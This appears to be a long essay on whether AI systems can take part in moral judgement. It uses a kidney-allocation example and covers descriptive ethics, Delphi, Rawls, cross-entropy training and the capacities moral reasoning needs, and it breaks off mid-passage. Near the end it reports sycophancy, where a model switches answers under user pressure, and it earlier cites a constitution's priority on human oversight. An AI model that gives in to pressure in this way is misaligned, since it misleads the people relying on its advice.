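# Epistemic Conditions for AI Participation in Moral Judgement

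## What would it mean for an AI to take part in moral judgement?

A moral judgement is a verdict, held for reasons, that something is right or wrong, or better or worse than something else. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to such judgements, and about what it would have to be able to do for its contribution to deserve any weight. Most of the recent debate concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

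Most of this literature uses "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers that test LLMs on moral questions, uses both words for what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. When an LLM falls short, the survey assigns that blame to the user or the developer.

Descriptive ethics is the study of what people judge to be right or wrong, while normative ethics is the study of what is right or wrong, whatever people judge. A historian who establishes that most people in some society accepted slavery has made a finding in descriptive ethics, but that finding doesn't make slavery any less wrong. An AI could in principle be very good at descriptive ethics and useless at normative ethics.

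### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital committee has one donor kidney and two patients who match it equally well. The younger patient is 35 and began dialysis a year ago. Her doctors expect a transplant to give her about twenty-five more years. The older patient is 60, has waited six years, and will probably die within months without a transplant. With one, he might live another ten years. (Real allocation is more complicated, and national rules settle much of it in advance, but researchers have put choices like this to people and to language models.) If the committee asks an AI for help, the AI could take any of four roles.

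The most limited way for an AI to take part in moral judgement is descriptive ethics, which means reporting what people think or how they have decided in the past. It might tell a hospital committee deciding which patient should receive a kidney that most respondents in public surveys favour the patient who stands to gain more years, if that is what the surveys show, or that the hospital has usually favoured the patient in greater danger. The committee can check this report against the records, but the report can be accurate even if the majority is wrong. It doesn't imply who should get the kidney unless the committee adds a premise, such as that a public hospital should follow public opinion.

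An AI that supplies considerations points out what bears on a choice and leaves the choice to people. It might mention the years each patient stands to gain, how soon each will die without the kidney, how long each has waited, and the chance that another kidney will become available in time for the younger patient. It might also ask whether the older patient has a relative who could donate. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) trace this role to the "Socratic" assistant proposed by the philosophers Lara and Deckers, which would give people the moral considerations they need to make their own informed decisions. Even this seemingly modest role involves normative ethics. An AI that lists waiting time but leaves out the patients' incomes has taken a view on what matters, and this can affect the decision because a committee cannot weigh a consideration it never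 hears of.

The AI could also give its verdict as advice, recommending one patient while leaving the committee free to refuse. In some of the proposals that Galatolo and colleagues review, users supply their own moral principles and the system identifies the action that fits them best. A hospital whose charter puts the patient in greatest danger first would get a recommendation for the older patient. Without such a charter, the AI has to draw on some moral outlook that the committee did not supply. Working from the user's principles avoids only part of the dispute over whose ethics the AI should apply. Galatolo and colleagues warn that such an assistant may become an echo chamber, and that someone must still rule out certain principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, which already means taking a moral stand.

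Last, the AI could decide who gets the kidney, and the surgical team would act on its decision. Galatolo and colleagues put this at the far end of the range of proposals and report two standing objections: that ethicists do not agree on a single theory for the machine to apply, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the ability to make them.

An AI can make a moral decision without being asked a moral question. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) study AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only replying in text. They define a verdict as the outcome an agent selects when it carries out a decisive action. In one of their simulations, a confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and a technical-support agent either recommends it or does not, without being asked about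 ethics. Waiting also counts as deciding, since every way of handling a situation leads to some outcome. A donor kidney keeps for only a day or two outside the body, so a system that controls its allocation and delays long enough has decided that nobody will receive it.

In practice the roles overlap. If the committee has ten minutes per case and has never overruled the AI, the AI's advice is in effect the decision, even though a human still signs the form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an LLM, describes long exchanges in which the system passed moral judgement on users' spending, dating and careers. The users asked things like "am I doing the right thing" and often adopted its prescriptions as their own standards.

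People also seem to want verdicts more than considerations. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to sort about 68,000 real chatbot prompts by whether the user asked for an answer or for material to think with. When people wanted a situation interpreted, or wanted to know whether something was fair or appropriate, over 90% of the requests were for the answer itself, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts personal guidance, with ethics as one of nine subject areas, at roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, or about 60,000.

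### How a language model comes to give moral answers

According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), the common view until recently was that a machine could gain moral understanding only if programmers wrote a moral theory into it, or if it learned values from people's choices or perhaps from some undiscovered counterpart of a human upbringing. Developers took a less direct approach.

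A developer begins training a model by running an enormous collection of writing through it. At each point the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and an automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what actually came next more probable. The collection includes court judgments, sermons, philosophy papers, advice columns and many arguments on internet forums. If a model that predicts such writing well is given the facts about two patients who need the same kidney, it will continue with the sort of thing people write about such cases.

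After this training alone, a model may respond to a question with another question, because that may be the most likely continuation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then on human feedback. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer an answer about the kidney that acknowledges both patients' claims before recommending one, the LLM will learn to answer that way, whether they preferred it because it was sound or because it was tactful.

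Some developers add written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar 2026) reported that the company uses the document directly in training, both to produce synthetic data (examples written by a model) and to rank responses. In Anthropic's work on relationship advice, for example, Claude wrote two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they kept to the constitution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the initial text-prediction stage, and from extra computation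 at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

These steps compare the model's answer with what people wrote, what raters preferred, or what a company's document lays down, not with the truth about who ought to get the kidney, if there is such a truth. That does not prove that the model has only learned to imitate. Children learn much of their morality from what other people say and approve of, and we do not conclude that adults cannot reason about it.

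### Performance and competence

Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs by any process, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing competence, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, "You can perform well but not understand." The article cites allocating organ transplants as a task for which the question of competence needs to be answered before an AI takes it on.

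Two AIs might both recommend the older patient, one because he will die soonest and the other because his file came second, and the second file usually won in the cases it learned from. They answer the committee's question equally well, and nobody could tell them apart by their verdicts. If the files were in the opposite order, only the first AI would still recommend him. This difference may not matter to someone who will use an AI once, on a case where she can check the answer, but it should matter to a hospital that will use it on hundreds of cases nobody has seen yet.

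The linguist Noam Chomsky, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. We ordinarily explain a person's good performance by their competence. Freire and colleagues argue that this inference is unsafe for LLMs, because good answers do not show that an LLM has the understanding that would normally lie behind them. They also distinguish moral competence from moral agency (the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does) and from moral status, which concerns whether a thing can itself be harmed. An AI might judge the claims of the two patients very well, though nobody could sensibly hold it responsible for the death of the one who lost.

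Researchers define "competence" differently. Snoswell and colleagues divide it into understanding moral concepts and reasons, and shaping one's behaviour accordingly. They hold that current LLMs are far better at the first than the second. If so, the gap matters a great deal for an AI that allocates kidneys but little for one that only lists considerations. Libert and colleagues look only at conduct. They ask, among other things, whether verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and they treat their proposed conditions as a minimum for any acceptable system. They are right to call this a minimum, since a system could consistently favour richer patients.

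### Reliability and legitimacy

An AI's competence would not settle whether it should take part in a moral decision, because a contributor can be reliable without its contribution being legitimate. A contributor is reliable if its contributions are good often enough, across the cases it will face, to be worth depending on. Its contribution is legitimate if it has a proper claim to play that role in that decision. This usually means that someone with authority over the decision gave it the role, and that the people affected can get an explanation and object. For example, a committee member who is often wrong still has a vote, while an outsider who is always right about the committee's cases does not.

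Reliability alone is not enough in the kidney case, because reasonable people disagree about whether to favour the patient in greater danger or the one who would gain more years. Philosophers call this reasonable pluralism, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that under it there is often no single correct answer. When there isn't one, nobody can count how often the AI is right, and the losing patient's complaint will be partly about who made the decision and how.

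This becomes harder when many people defer to the same few systems. Cheng and colleagues worry that the companies behind those systems would then gain disproportionate influence over people's values and judgements. A hundred hospital committees with different members will make different mistakes, and patients in one city can point to what happened in another. If all hundred follow one AI, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and patients will lose that comparison.

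Developers do not treat good reasoning as sufficient. Askell and Carlsmith rank human oversight above ethics among Claude's priorities, so Claude is not to undermine people's ability to stop or correct it, even when it is confident in its reasoning. They argue that training is imperfect and may have left Claude with mistaken views or harmful values, which people need to be able to find and correct. The argument applies to the present period, and they expect to revise the document.

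### The two questions

The capacities an AI needs, and whether a test could show that it has them, depend on its role. To report opinion, the AI must know accurately what people think, but it does not need a moral view of its own, and the committee can check its report against the surveys. A list of considerations is harder to check, but the committee can ask experienced ethicists what is missing, even if they disagree about some of the entries. If the AI recommends or decides between the two patients, there is no answer key that both families would accept. A test would have to examine how the AI reached its verdict, but the reasons an LLM gives for an answer are not always the ones that produced it.

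## Can moral judgement be learned from records of past judgements?

Where there is no agreed answer key, a developer can use people's own judgements instead. The developer collects verdicts on a great many situations and trains a model to predict them, and the model then gives verdicts on situations that nobody in the record has judged. The most prominent attempt is Delphi, a 2021 open-source system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

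### Delphi and the Norm Bank

Delphi takes a short description of a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", and outputs a label (good, bad or up to the individual) with a phrase such as "it's rude". The team started from a language model already trained on common-sense questions, because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin depends on knowing what a live wire does. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations.

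The Norm Bank's 1.7 million entries come from far fewer separate judgements. The team merged four existing datasets and multiplied the entries by turning statements into questions, adding context to bare actions, and reversing judgements to make false statements for the model to reject. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) traced many of the situations to Reddit, especially to a section where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements, and where the datasets report the workers' backgrounds, most were white, educated and American.

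On situations held out of training, Delphi's verdicts agreed with the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, agreed 60.2% of the time, or 82.8% when the prompt included examples, and GPT-4 (2023) agreed 79.5% of the time without examples. Developers have long since replaced both models, so these comparisons are dated. They were also an odd test of moral judgement, because they counted any disagreement with the crowdworkers as an error, even if there was a good reason for it. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, which suggests that the underlying language model already contained most of the information needed to predict the crowdworkers' judgements.

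Delphi did more than look up stored answers. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classed exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong. The team wrote 259 situations in which added context might change the verdict, and Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. When the team also counted how far it moved, agreement fell to 74.5%.

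Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. It also sometimes gave wrong answers to questions that almost anyone would get right, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. To test for bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted the Declaration for 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those about economic groups, such as the poor and the homeless.

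Jiang and colleagues had to use a standard from outside the Norm Bank to count these as errors. If the crowdworkers' own prejudices caused the denials, Delphi predicted its sources accurately, and we can tell that something went wrong only by comparing its answers with the Declaration.

### What Rawls asked for

Jiang and colleagues started from examples rather than rules for two reasons. Abstract rules conflict in practice, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, and a researcher who picks the rules builds in more of their own values than one who collects other people's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to the American philosopher John Rawls, whom they read as proposing to put many scenarios to many people and look for patterns in their answers. Rawls asked for much more than that in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951).

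Rawls's procedure starts with competent judges. They need only ordinary intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, be willing to reconsider, allow for their own biases, and be able to imagine each interest at stake as if it were their own. Rawls refused to define competence by their verdicts because he wanted to use those verdicts as evidence for moral principles. The argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

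Rawls counted only some of a competent judge's verdicts as considered judgments. He excluded any verdict from which the judge stood to gain or lose, any she felt unsure of, and any she reached without a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could state their side. He also excluded verdicts on hypothetical cases. The judgments had to be stable, so if competent judges decided similar cases differently at different times, none of those verdicts qualified.

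The next task is to find a few principles, stated in ordinary language, that would yield the same verdict in each case if any competent person applied them consistently. To deserve acceptance, Rawls held, the principles should win free agreement after open discussion, help settle cases still in dispute, and sometimes prevail over the judgments they came from. In his example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for such traits, those who assigned the blame often decide that they were mistaken.

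Delphi collects judgements but omits most of the rest of Rawls's procedure. The Norm Bank's situations are mostly a line long, so nobody inquired into the facts or heard the parties. The team had no direct access to the original annotators and could not have picked them by Rawls's criteria. Training produces 11 billion numerical settings, which nobody can read as a principle, dispute, or compare with a verdict to decide which of the two to revise.

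By 1971 Rawls had developed this last idea into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person using it compares her judgments about cases with the principles that might explain them, and revises either until they agree. In the narrow version, she mostly looks for principles that fit her initial judgments. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for each, and what she knows from fields such as psychology and economics. She may give up any of her initial judgments, and might even end up with a completely different moral outlook.

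Philosophers disagree about which judgments should enter the process. Rawls proposed setting aside those that people hold with little confidence. Critics object that a weakly held judgment may be the one most likely to correct the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels only a weak and unclear pull towards equality. A dataset that keeps only the majority's label for each situation could similarly lose minority views that would help correct the majority's.

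### Adding principles from above

Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only half of what Rawls had in mind, and they tried twice to supply the other half. One attempt was Delphi+, for which they collected some 78,000 questions that the public had put to an online demo of Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and paid annotators to correct the wrong answers. The team chose which gaps to fill, but the new answers still came from a crowd. Training on the corrections cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%.

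Their hybrid system brings in actual rules, which they adapted from ten principles that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought most thoughtful people use, such as not killing and not causing pain. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system splits the event into parts, writes paraphrases, and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It also applies the rules, and then marks which verdicts contradict each other. It keeps the set of verdicts that makes this sum as large as possible:

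Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that verdict. Each contradicting pair has an xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have weight 3, while its verdicts on the parts and those from the rules have weight 1. If Delphi's verdict on an event is "neutral" and four rule-based verdicts are "negative", keeping the four and dropping Delphi's gives 4 + 4 = 8. Keeping only Delphi's gives 3 + 4 = 7, and keeping all five gives 7 + 0 = 7, so the system drops Delphi's verdict. Its answer is the majority verdict among those that remain.

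The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on a set of morally charged questions that Delphi found hard, and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The loss is small, but the problem is general, because a principle that corrects the record will lower the score on any test drawn from that record. The improvement is also hard to interpret. The correct answers to the hard questions were the majority verdicts of five annotators, so the improvement shows that rules bring the system closer to what people think about unusual cases. The team say that they used Gert's list of ten rules without endorsing it and that other lists would also work. Choosing a list is therefore a moral judgement that someone other than the system has to make.

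### What the training achieves

The usual training method rewards a model for giving high probability to the answers in the record. In the notation of Talat and colleagues, the record is a list of situations sₙ, each with a person's judgement jₙ, and training makes the following quantity, called the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

The term p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability that the model gives to the judgement the person made. An entry adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is near 1 and a great deal when it is near 0.

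Take an invented population from the past in which 80% of people think it acceptable to dismiss a woman from her job when she marries. A developer asks thousands of them and trains a model on the answers. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of p, its average loss on this question is

L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), equals zero, which is at p = 0.8. The same holds for any question and any split of opinion, because cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. One depends only on how divided the people are, so training cannot reduce it. The other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the people's, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when they match exactly. A perfect learner therefore reproduces the split of opinion in the poll.

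| Probability the model gives to "acceptable" | Average loss | Share of new answers its likelier verdict matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | 20% |

If the perfect learner has to give a single verdict, it outputs "acceptable" and matches 80% of the answers from people outside the training data, the most any single verdict could match. If the testers treat the majority's view as correct, it scores 100%. A model that firmly condemned the practice would have the worst loss in the table and score 20% on the first test and zero on the second.

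No term in the formula represents whether the dismissals are wrong. If two worlds had identical records, but the practice was wrong in one and harmless in the other, training would produce the same model in both. The perfect learner has therefore learned only a fact about the population.

The 80% majority would almost certainly be right if each person had a better than even chance of being right and people made their mistakes independently. But people who grow up with the same custom tend to make the same mistake, so mistakes are not independent in the cases where a majority is most likely to be wrong. And nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the people who gave them are reliable on that question.

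Real models learn many questions at once. The same population might believe that employers should dismiss people only for bad work, and might never think of dismissing a man because he married. If the record left out the question about dismissing women who marry, a model might extend the general rule and condemn the practice. If the developer then added that question with its answers, further training would pull the model back towards 80% approval. The model would predict the population's answers better, but it would lose what may have been its best moral judgement.

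### Averages and verdicts

Talat and colleagues criticised the 2021 version of Delphi, but most of their critique applies to any system of this kind. They argue that even a model that generalises well could at best reproduce a poll of the people whose judgements are in the data, at the time they gave them, which is what the calculation above shows. They also object that the record mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", though doing so is unwise but hardly immoral. Its output for drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" both for Mormons and for pregnant women, though the reason is religion in one case and health in the other.

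Talat and colleagues also object to the 2021 paper's presentation of Delphi as descriptive ethics. They argue that a moral judgement ranks ways the world could be, so a system that issues one is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. They seem right, since a user who describes an ignored phone call and reads "it's rude" has received a claim about the phone call, with no mention of crowdworkers. This part of the problem is easy to fix, though. If the output were "most of the US crowdworkers we asked would call this rude", it would be a report of opinion. Jiang and colleagues do state that they don't necessarily endorse the Norm Bank's judgements and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions, but such disclaimers don't change the form of the answers.

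Averaging works for some questions. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way, because moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, do not have one answer that anybody can check. They note that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and that a model trained on those majorities' judgements could reproduce it. Delphi outputs the likeliest verdict rather than an average, which excludes minority views even more completely. Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, and that a model built from existing verdicts amounts to "populism without democracy" because it relies on majority opinion without giving anyone a chance to argue back.

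The objection is stronger without the claim that moral questions have no single answer. Saying that the majority is wrong about the Roma presupposes that some answers are better than others. The objection depends only on the premise that a majority can be mistaken, which is hard to deny.

### When judgements change

Records of past judgements also reflect the values of their time. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines built on current consensus will slow moral progress even if they reproduce that consensus faithfully. They count a change in people's values as progress if it makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely without increasing human rights violations. They allow that there may be other kinds of progress, and they don't offer a full list of correct values. Their main example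 is the environment, where they think present norms fall far short of what is needed to address the climate and ecological crises.

They argue that people trust automated systems that agree with them, so developers who want customers will build machines that reflect prevailing views. People also tend to stop questioning a system that usually seems right, as pilots do with an autopilot. Yet moral progress has generally come from minorities who persuaded a majority, and each time someone hands a decision to a machine, the minority has less chance to be heard on it. In the invented population, a person who asked a random neighbour about dismissing married women had a one in five chance of hearing an objection, but would have had no chance of hearing one by asking the model for its verdict.

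Kenward and Sinclair also borrow the idea of a "frozen accident" from legal scholarship. English employment law still contains rules made for masters and servants, partly because later rules came to depend on them, and widely used machine verdicts could become entrenched in the same way. Building in more progressive values would not easily solve this, because an engineer has no mandate to choose them and people often resent those who seem to claim moral superiority.

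This argument rests on analogies with law, autopilots and human psychology. It does not measure how a moral machine affects people's opinions, and it assumes that users get a verdict without the opposing case. A machine that held people to the existing consensus would also slow change for the worse as well as for the better. Still, the mechanism is plausible wherever a system gives many people the same short answer.

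A developer who retrains a model on fresh judgements has to know which changes to follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks.

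On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted a lot than for the steadiest people. Predictions for the people who shifted a lot also mostly got worse over time.

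Most importantly, the choices revealed little about why people changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and making less effort, in which case a developer should ignore the later answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the developer should follow the later answers. The recorded choices are consistent with both explanations. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learning from choices alone has a basic limitation here and that developers need people's reasons as well. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients over a matter of days, so the study provides little evidence about doctors or about moral change over decades. But the same difficulty would arise over decades. If a record shows 80% approval, the loss function is the same whether four people in five always approve, everyone approves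 four times in five, or approval was universal and has begun to fall.

### What else is in the record

Records of past moral judgement can include arguments as well as the verdicts assumed so far. A library also contains the pamphlets of people who campaigned against the majority, and a model trained on the whole library can learn from their arguments. Even from much narrower data, Delphi learned the difference between how people live and how they think they ought to live. When Jiang and colleagues changed the statements in their human rights test from "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. A record that contains both can provide grounds for criticising its own contents.

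Training rewards a model as much for predicting a sermon in defence of slavery as for predicting one against it, regardless of which argument is better. But being able to follow a careful argument helps a model predict how the argument continues, and that ability could carry over to questions its author never considered. Whether it does in practice is an open question, which researchers could investigate with models trained only on old text.

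People also learn their morality from the past, and reflective equilibrium begins with the judgments a person already holds. Rawls held that whether a judgment is justified depends on whether it withstands a reasonable procedure for testing it, not on what caused it. If he is right, dismissing an AI's recommendation about a kidney merely because the AI learned from old verdicts is as mistaken as dismissing a doctor's because she learned from her teachers. But the comparison is limited, because the doctor can change her mind in the middle of an argument and keep the new view, works among colleagues who had other teachers, and has to live with the people she judges.

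Current models also learn from general text, people's preferences between answers, and sometimes written principles, as well as recorded verdicts. Principles such as those in Claude's constitution play a role somewhat like that of Gert's rules in the hybrid.

The original problem returns at the preference stage. The standard formula, which Keswani and colleagues also use, scores each option so that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. If 80% of raters prefer an answer that excuses a practice to one that condemns it, the excusing answer scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Unless something constrains it, a model trained on these scores will end up giving the majority's favourite nearly every time, rather than 80% of the time.

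These replies refute the claim that a system trained on the past can only repeat it. That claim would also rule out human moral reasoning, and it overlooks the arguments in the record. A narrower objection still holds, which is that a model's agreement with the record shows that it can predict the people who made it, but not that they were right. Where they were wrong, training that rewards only agreement pushes the model towards their mistake. Correcting it requires something other than the count of verdicts, such as an argument, a principle, a new fact, or a complaint from someone the practice harms. Kenward and Sinclair's worry about many people taking their verdicts from one source also remains, because it would apply even to a system that reasoned well.

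For the hospital committee, much depends on how the AI supports its recommendation. The AI may offer more than a report of past opinion, for instance that the older man will die within months while the younger patient can safely wait for another kidney. The committee can then check both claims and decide how much they matter, and it makes little difference where the AI got the idea.

Cases where an AI departs from the record are hard to assess. Delphi's failure on genocide and jobs departed from what nearly everyone thinks, and so did the abolitionists' view of slavery in many places where they first argued it. If we score judgements by their agreement with past ones, both count as errors.

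## What capacities does sound moral reasoning require?

Delphi's verdict on genocide and the abolitionists' verdict on slavery both departed from common opinion, but the abolitionists could defend theirs. They could describe what enslaved people suffered, explain why it mattered, and answer the people who disagreed. So to assess a judgement that departs from common opinion, we have to look at the reasoning behind it.

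*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines moral reasoning as starting from a question q and a moral theory T and producing a judgement j with a justification r. The justification must validly derive j from the principles of T and the morally relevant features of q. A system that predicts verdicts only has to estimate how likely people are to give each one. A system could do either task well and fail at the other.

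### Six capacities

Suppose the hospital committee gives the AI both patients' complete records, each several hundred pages long, instead of a summary. In the older man's file, among unrelated paperwork, a social worker has noted that his daughter has offered him a kidney and is waiting for the result of her compatibility test. If she is a match, he may not need the kidney the committee is about to allocate.

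An AI must be able to notice morally relevant facts in a mass of detail, or it will pass over the note. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this ability moral sensitivity. They argue that most tests leave it out because the person who writes a test case has already selected the relevant facts. The writer drops eye-catching but irrelevant details such as the weather, keeps only those that obviously matter, describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and presents an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that any fact in a short description is there for a reason. The usual version of the kidney case, with its two ages, two waiting times and two prognoses, gives an AI most of this help. Kierans and colleagues add that nobody has a general method for finding the relevant features of a situation, so tests cover only the features their designers anticipated.

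The AI also has to recognize what reasons the facts give. It might mention the daughter's offer as family background without connecting it to how badly her father needs this kidney. It might also misread a reason. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, which uses kidney allocation as its test case, raises the possibility that a patient's age matters only as a proxy for life expectancy. If so, an AI that counts both the man's age and his shorter life expectancy against him has counted one reason twice.

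Some of the reasons will conflict, since the man's urgency favours him and the woman's extra years favour her. An AI that could not weigh them might list the points on each side and prefer the patient with the longer list. Zhu and Lazar reject the view that moral reasoning means listing as many considerations as possible. Simple arithmetic doesn't work either. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* ridicules the idea of subtracting four kilograms of blame for causing one's own kidney disease from five kilograms of dependants. The weight of one fact can depend on another. For example, the woman's twenty-five extra years count for less tonight if she will probably get them from a later kidney.

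The verdict must then fit the weighing. Kilov and colleagues had people and models divide 100 points among the features they identified. Suppose the AI gives 50 points to urgency, 20 to waiting time and 30 to years gained, and then recommends the younger patient. Urgency and waiting time both favour the man, so the recommendation contradicts the AI's own weighing unless it can explain what else led to the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which some of the 13 models it covers gave more advanced moral justifications than their choices of action reflected. It is hard to check whether a verdict fits the reasoning behind it. Zhu and Lazar used lists of points that a good analysis should include, and they acknowledge that such lists cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the analysis. That would require testing the argument for fallacies and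 coherence.

The result of the daughter's test is not in the file. An AI that recognises missing information would tell the committee to call the laboratory, or at least warn that its recommendation depends on the result. An AI without this capacity would name a patient, and the committee might never learn that a result was pending. Kilov and colleagues note that a model may do well on standard tests even if it always gives a verdict. But more questions are not always better. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had only a few minutes to choose a recipient. An AI advising him should ask only for facts that could change the decision and that someone can find out in time.

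Finally, the AI should revise its view in response to a good argument but not to mere pressure. Suppose it has recommended the man because the woman can safely wait. If a surgeon replies that the woman has unusual antibodies and may not find another match for years, the AI should reconsider, because its main premise no longer holds. If the surgeon only says "Are you sure? I really think it should be her", it should not switch. Zhu and Lazar mention sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the documented effects of the training that follows text prediction. An AI could also make the opposite mistake and repeat its recommendation after hearing about the antibodies. The distinction between argument and pressure isn't perfectly sharp. An experienced surgeon's insistence is some evidence that she knows something relevant, so the AI should ask her what it is.

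### Two lists of abilities

Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five dimensions, and Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities. Seth Lazar worked on both papers, and the lists largely agree.

| Capacity | Kilov and colleagues | Zhu and Lazar |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing relevant facts | Identify morally relevant features | Identify morally relevant facts |
| Seeing what reasons they give | Assign moral reasons to the features | Convert the facts into moral considerations |
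| Weighing conflicting reasons | Determine how important each feature is | Weigh conflicting considerations, with or without principles |
| Reaching a verdict that fits | Combine the reasons into an overall judgement | Recommend a reasonable action that coheres with the weighing |
| Recognising missing information | Identify further information worth seeking | Not listed |
| Revising for good arguments only | Not listed | Not listed |

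Kilov and colleagues had respondents weight the features before giving reasons for them, while Zhu and Lazar put the reasons first. Zhu and Lazar's order seems better, since it is hard to decide how much six years of waiting should count without knowing why it counts. If waiting matters because a queue is fair, a year should count equally for everyone. But if it matters because dialysis is miserable, a year should count for less when the patient has tolerated dialysis well.

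Zhu and Lazar are also stricter about the verdict. Kilov and colleagues had raters compare how well two responses combined their reasons into "clear, overall moral conclusions", but a conclusion can be clear without following from the reasons. Neither list includes revision, perhaps because both studies examined single answers to written cases, and an AI can show that it revises well only if someone challenges its answer.

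Kilov and colleagues point out that mistakes at an early step carry over into later ones, which makes it hard to assess each ability separately. An AI that missed the social worker's note might weigh everything else perfectly and still recommend the kidney for a man who doesn't need it. Kilov and colleagues suggest that future studies give every respondent the same inputs at each stage. A committee could do something similar by checking the facts itself and asking the AI only to weigh them, although the committee would then have to notice the relevant facts without the AI's help.

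### Hills on moral understanding

Both lists concern one case at a time. The philosopher Alison Hills also requires the ability to apply a reason to other cases. She set out her account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). In the 2013 version, a person who understands why a moral claim p is true must judge that p, judge that q is the reason why p, and grasp that reason. This grasp consists of six abilities.

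Let p be "the older patient should get the kidney" and q be "he will die within months without it, and she can safely wait". Let p′ and q′ be a similar claim and reason, for instance about two patients who need the last intensive-care bed. In suitable circumstances, someone who understands why p can:

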